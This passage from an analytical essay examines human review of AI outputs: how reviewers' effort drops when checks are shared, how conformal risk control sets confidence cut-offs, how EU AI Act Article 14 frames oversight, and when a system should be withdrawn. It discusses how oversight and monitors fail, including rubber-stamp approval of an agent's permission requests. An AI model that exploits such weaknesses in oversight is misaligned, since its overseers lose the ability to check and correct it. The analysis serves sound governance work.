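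Adding a second reviewer helps less than one might expect, because people tend to make less effort when they know that someone else is checking the same thing. Two reviewers who each caught 80% of errors independently would together catch 96%. If less effort means each catches only half, together they catch 75%, which is less than one careful reviewer would catch alone.

More recent work on AI raises similar concerns. Chiodo and colleagues cite Sele and Chugunova (2024), whose research suggests that people are more willing to use AI when a human is in the loop, but that the human may reduce its accuracy. They also cite Elish's idea of a "moral crumple zone", in which the human takes the blame for a faulty system and so helps to keep it in use. A company that wants someone to blame can therefore benefit from having a reviewer, even one with no real chance of catching an error.

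A person who approves all of an agent's requests for permission without reading them provides no more protection than the automatic reply that GPT-6 Astra received in AISI's test.

### Setting a cut-off from checked examples

To review only the riskier outputs, a company needs a way to identify them. The usual method is selective prediction, in which a program gives each answer a confidence score and the system answers by itself only if the score meets a cut-off. Otherwise it abstains, and a person can take over. *Hierarchical Group-Conditional Conformal Risk Control for Selective Prediction in Language Models* (2026) defines coverage as the share of cases the system answers itself, and selective risk as the average loss on those cases. A stricter cut-off usually lowers the risk but also reduces coverage.

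Sampling can help produce the score. If a model gives the same answer in nine out of ten draws, that answer is more likely to be right than one it gives in three out of ten. But comparing draws doesn't expose mistakes that the model makes nearly every time, like those that remained after majority voting in Kim and colleagues' tests.

A company could pick a cut-off that did well on past cases, but that result may be partly luck. Conformal methods choose a cut-off with a statistical guarantee, using examples with known correct answers, called calibration data. "Calibration" here does not refer to how well outputs match requests. According to *Asymptotic Risk Calibration for Selective Question Answering* (2026), conformal prediction was designed for sets of possible answers and limits how often the set misses an acceptable one. Conformal risk control extends this to other kinds of loss, such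 as the share of names that a model fails to find in a text.

Kotte (2026), in *When Can Conformal Risk Control Certify LLM Outputs?*, describes a version that adds a safety margin to the error rate in the calibration data:

$$U = \hat{R} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/\delta)}{2n}}$$

$\hat{R}$ is the average error among the $n$ examples that score above the cut-off, and $\delta$ is the accepted risk that the guarantee fails. The company starts with a very strict cut-off and loosens it step by step until $U$ exceeds the target, then keeps the last cut-off that met the target.

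Suppose a company has 1,000 checked answers, wants at most 10% errors among the answers that no person reviews, and sets $\delta$ at 0.1:

| Lowest score the system answers | Answers | Errors | Error rate | Upper limit U |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 400 | 8 | 2% | 8.1% |
| 0.8 | 600 | 24 | 4% | 9.0% |
| 0.7 | 800 | 56 | 7% | 11.3% |
| None | 1,000 | 120 | 12% | 15.9% |

The company sets the cut-off at 0.8 and so sends four answers in ten to a person. The observed error rate is still below 10% at 0.7, but with 800 examples this could be luck. A cut-off chosen from calibration data in this way has at least a 90% chance of being one at which no more than 10% of unreviewed answers will be wrong.

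This guarantee covers the average error rate of all unreviewed answers, but the review rule depends on the risk of each answer. Moving the cut-off from 0.8 to 0.7 would leave 200 more answers unreviewed, and 32 of them (16%) are wrong, although the average error rate would be only 7%. If a review costs $2 and catches 80% of errors, those 200 answers are worth reviewing when an error costs more than about $16. If an error costs $10,000, the company should review even the 400 best answers, because their 2% error rate is far above the 0.025% at which review becomes worthwhile. A 10% target doesn't help with this decision because it doesn't reflect how bad an error is.

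An average error rate can also hide a much higher rate for one group. If 90% of the unreviewed answers are in English and 5% of those are wrong, while the other 10% are in Turkish and half of those are wrong, the overall error rate is 9.5%, and the company would still meet its target.

### What happened when Kotte tested the method

Kotte, an independent researcher, tried three versions of the safety margin on six open-weight models with 3 to 72 billion parameters. The models found names in texts, answered factual questions, took multiple-choice tests and extracted data into a fixed format. Their average confidence ranged from 74% to 97%, but their error rates ranged from 3% on data extraction to 80% on one set of questions.

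There were 716 combinations of model, dataset, confidence score and target, with targets of up to 20% error. Depending on the margin, Kotte could certify a cut-off for only 51 to 80 of them, or 7% to 11%. This was mostly the models' fault. If a model makes too many mistakes, no choice of cut-off can help without sending a large share of its work to people. With an average error of $e$ and a target of $r$, the smallest share that people have to handle is

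$$\frac{e-r}{1-r}$$

On one test of finding names, the largest model had an average error of 24%. To reduce the error to 10% among the answers that no one reviews, people would have to review at least 15.6% of the texts. Out of 1,000 answers, 240 would be wrong. Even with a perfect score that identified only wrong answers, people would have to review 156 of them, leaving 84 errors among the other 844 answers. The smallest model had an error of 42%, so people would have to review at least 35.6% of its texts. Real scores are imperfect, so the true shares would be higher.

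All this assumes that future cases resemble the calibration data. Strictly, the cases must be independent draws from the same source, or at least exchangeable, meaning that their order carries no information. Newer methods, such as the one in *Stability-Compensated Threshold Calibration for Selection-Conditioned Risk Control in Large Language Models* (2026), still need one of these assumptions. *Entropy Alone is Insufficient for Safe Selective Prediction in LLMs* (2026) also uses checked examples to set a cut-off, but claims no guarantee when conditions change.

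Kotte tested what happens when the assumption fails by setting a cut-off on one dataset and using it on another. The model's average error on the new data was always above the target, and the system missed its target in 14 of 16 cases. A method that adjusts the cut-off after each result missed it just as often, although it worked well when conditions changed gradually. A monitor that received every correct answer did better because it certified none of the 16, but a company that had all those answers wouldn't need the model.

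These methods also deal with error rates much higher than the review rule may allow. Using the formula for $U$, a company would have to check about 24 million answers and find no errors to show that the rate was below 0.00025. The rule of three, which suits rare errors better, requires 12,000. A hospital could check that many letters, but it would have to start again whenever the developer changed the model.

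### What Article 14 requires

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires human oversight of high-risk systems, such as those used in hiring or credit scoring. The oversight must be "commensurate with the risks, level of autonomy and context of use". The provider, who will often be the developer, must build oversight measures into the system or identify measures for the deployer to carry out. The people overseeing the system must be able to understand its limits, notice when something goes wrong, disregard or reverse an output, and stop the system. The provider must also enable them to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too much on a machine's output.

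None of this includes a failure rate, a score or a cut-off. In general, the article requires that people can oversee the system effectively while it is in use, not that a person reviews each output. The only number it sets applies to systems that identify someone remotely from their face or another physical feature. The deployer may not act on the result until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it, except in police, migration, border control and asylum work where the law considers this disproportionate. Separate confirmation matters because two people who rely on each other may catch less than one person working alone.

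The article covers three parts of the review rule in words. "Risks" includes both $p$ and $L$, and the provisions on understanding and automation bias concern $d$. The article doesn't explain how to weigh these three parts against the cost of review.

Technical standards could fill this gap. Manheim and Homewood point out that the Act leaves it to standards bodies to define meaningful oversight. However, in 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules for high-risk systems, partly because harmonised standards for them were missing. It is still unclear whether the finished standards will contain a number.

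Inspectors may not need a cut-off to test whether oversight works. The tests anticipated in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?* (2025) range from simple checklists to expensive experiments. A checklist could confirm that a hiring system has a stop button and trained operators, but it would not reveal whether the operators approve every recommendation. Inspectors could detect that with an experiment in which they plant unjustified rejections among the recommendations and count how many the operators notice.

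The duties for high-risk systems were originally due to apply from 2 August 2026, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *The AI Act Implementation Timeline*. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, published in July 2026, postponed them. Under the amended *Article 113*, they will apply from 2 December 2027 to systems that are high-risk because of their use, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to those covered by EU product safety law.

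### Arbitrary, callous or uncertain

Close to the threshold, it hardly matters whether an output is reviewed, so a cut-off is less arbitrary than it may seem. In the example with a $10,000 loss, review costs $2 per output. It prevents an expected loss of $2.08 when the risk is 0.00026, just above the threshold, and $1.92 when the risk is 0.00024, just below it. A threshold would be arbitrary if nobody could check its inputs. People can measure whether a reviewer catches 80% of harmful answers, but it is much harder to measure whether override deserves a weight of 0.30.

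A more serious complaint is that some harms shouldn't have a price. The company pays for the review, while a patient suffers the liver damage. If the company sets $L$ at the compensation it expects to pay, it will review too little whenever victims can't prove their case. It should at least set $L$ at the full loss to everyone affected, even though any figure for a death will be controversial.

Refusing to set a price doesn't work either. The chance of a fatal mistake is rarely zero, so the company would have to review every output, and since reviewers miss some mistakes, it couldn't send any. People who reject the calculation therefore also need to accept some risk above zero. A sensible compromise is to set a firm limit for severe harm and use expected costs only below it. For example, if no more than one output in a million may do severe harm after review, and reviewers catch 80% of severe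 mistakes, the company may not send an output whose risk before review is above five in a million, however much it would earn.

Some decisions may call for a person even if the expected harm is low. Someone who loses a benefit may be entitled to have a human consider their case and explain the refusal, no matter how well anyone controls the software. New Zealand's claims software was consistent with this because it left every refusal to staff.

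The measured risk may also be too uncertain to use. If a developer finds no harmful answers in 3,000 trials, the true rate could still be as high as about 0.001, at 95% confidence. The threshold of 0.00025 lies within that range, so the developer can't tell from this test whether review is worthwhile. Uncertainty about how many harmful answers reviewers catch matters much less, since a detection rate between 71% and 87% puts the threshold between 0.00023 and 0.00028.

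A cautious company would use the upper limit and review outputs until it had about 12,000 without a harmful one. It would also need to keep checking a random sample of the outputs below the cut-off to find out if they had become more dangerous. When it counts failures, it has to allow for those its reviewers miss. If reviewers catch 80% of failures and find eight, there were probably about ten.

### When review is the wrong remedy

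The review rule compares reviewing an output with sending it unreviewed, but both may be bad choices. Suppose the chance of harm is 0.05. The expected cost is then $500 without review and $102 with it, so the rule strongly favours review. But if each output is worth only $5 to its users, the company shouldn't run the system.

To include this option, let $B$ be the benefit of an output. Sending it is worth $B - pL$, reviewing it is worth $B - c - p(1-d)L$ on average, and not using the system is worth nothing. (This ignores the benefit lost when a reviewer blocks an output, which is tiny when harm is rare.) With a benefit of $5 and the earlier figures of $10,000 and $2, the best choice depends on the risk and on the reviewers:

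| Chance that the output is harmful | Reviewers catch 80% | Reviewers catch 20% |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.00025 | Send | Send |
| 0.00025 to 0.0005 | Review | Send |
| 0.0005 to 0.0015 | Review | Don't use the system |
| Above 0.0015 | Don't use the system | Don't use the system |

If reviewers catch only 20%, review is never the best choice, because any risk high enough to justify paying them is too high to run the system at all. A measurement showing that the developer has little control may therefore be a reason to withdraw the system or restrict its use, and adding a reviewer could just make a bad system look acceptable.

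Manheim and Homewood reach a similar conclusion without the arithmetic. They argue that meaningful supervision isn't always possible, and that a company can't prove it exists by saying there is a human in the loop. They say the company should document which risk each measure addresses, what the person does, what conditions the measure depends on, how it can fail and when someone will re-examine it. They accept that some uses, such as a text-based game, may need little or no supervision because not much can go wrong.

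Review can also become pointless when there is too much of it. On the set of questions where Kotte's models were wrong 80% of the time, a company with a target of 10% errors would have to send at least 78% of the questions to people, and might as well send them all.
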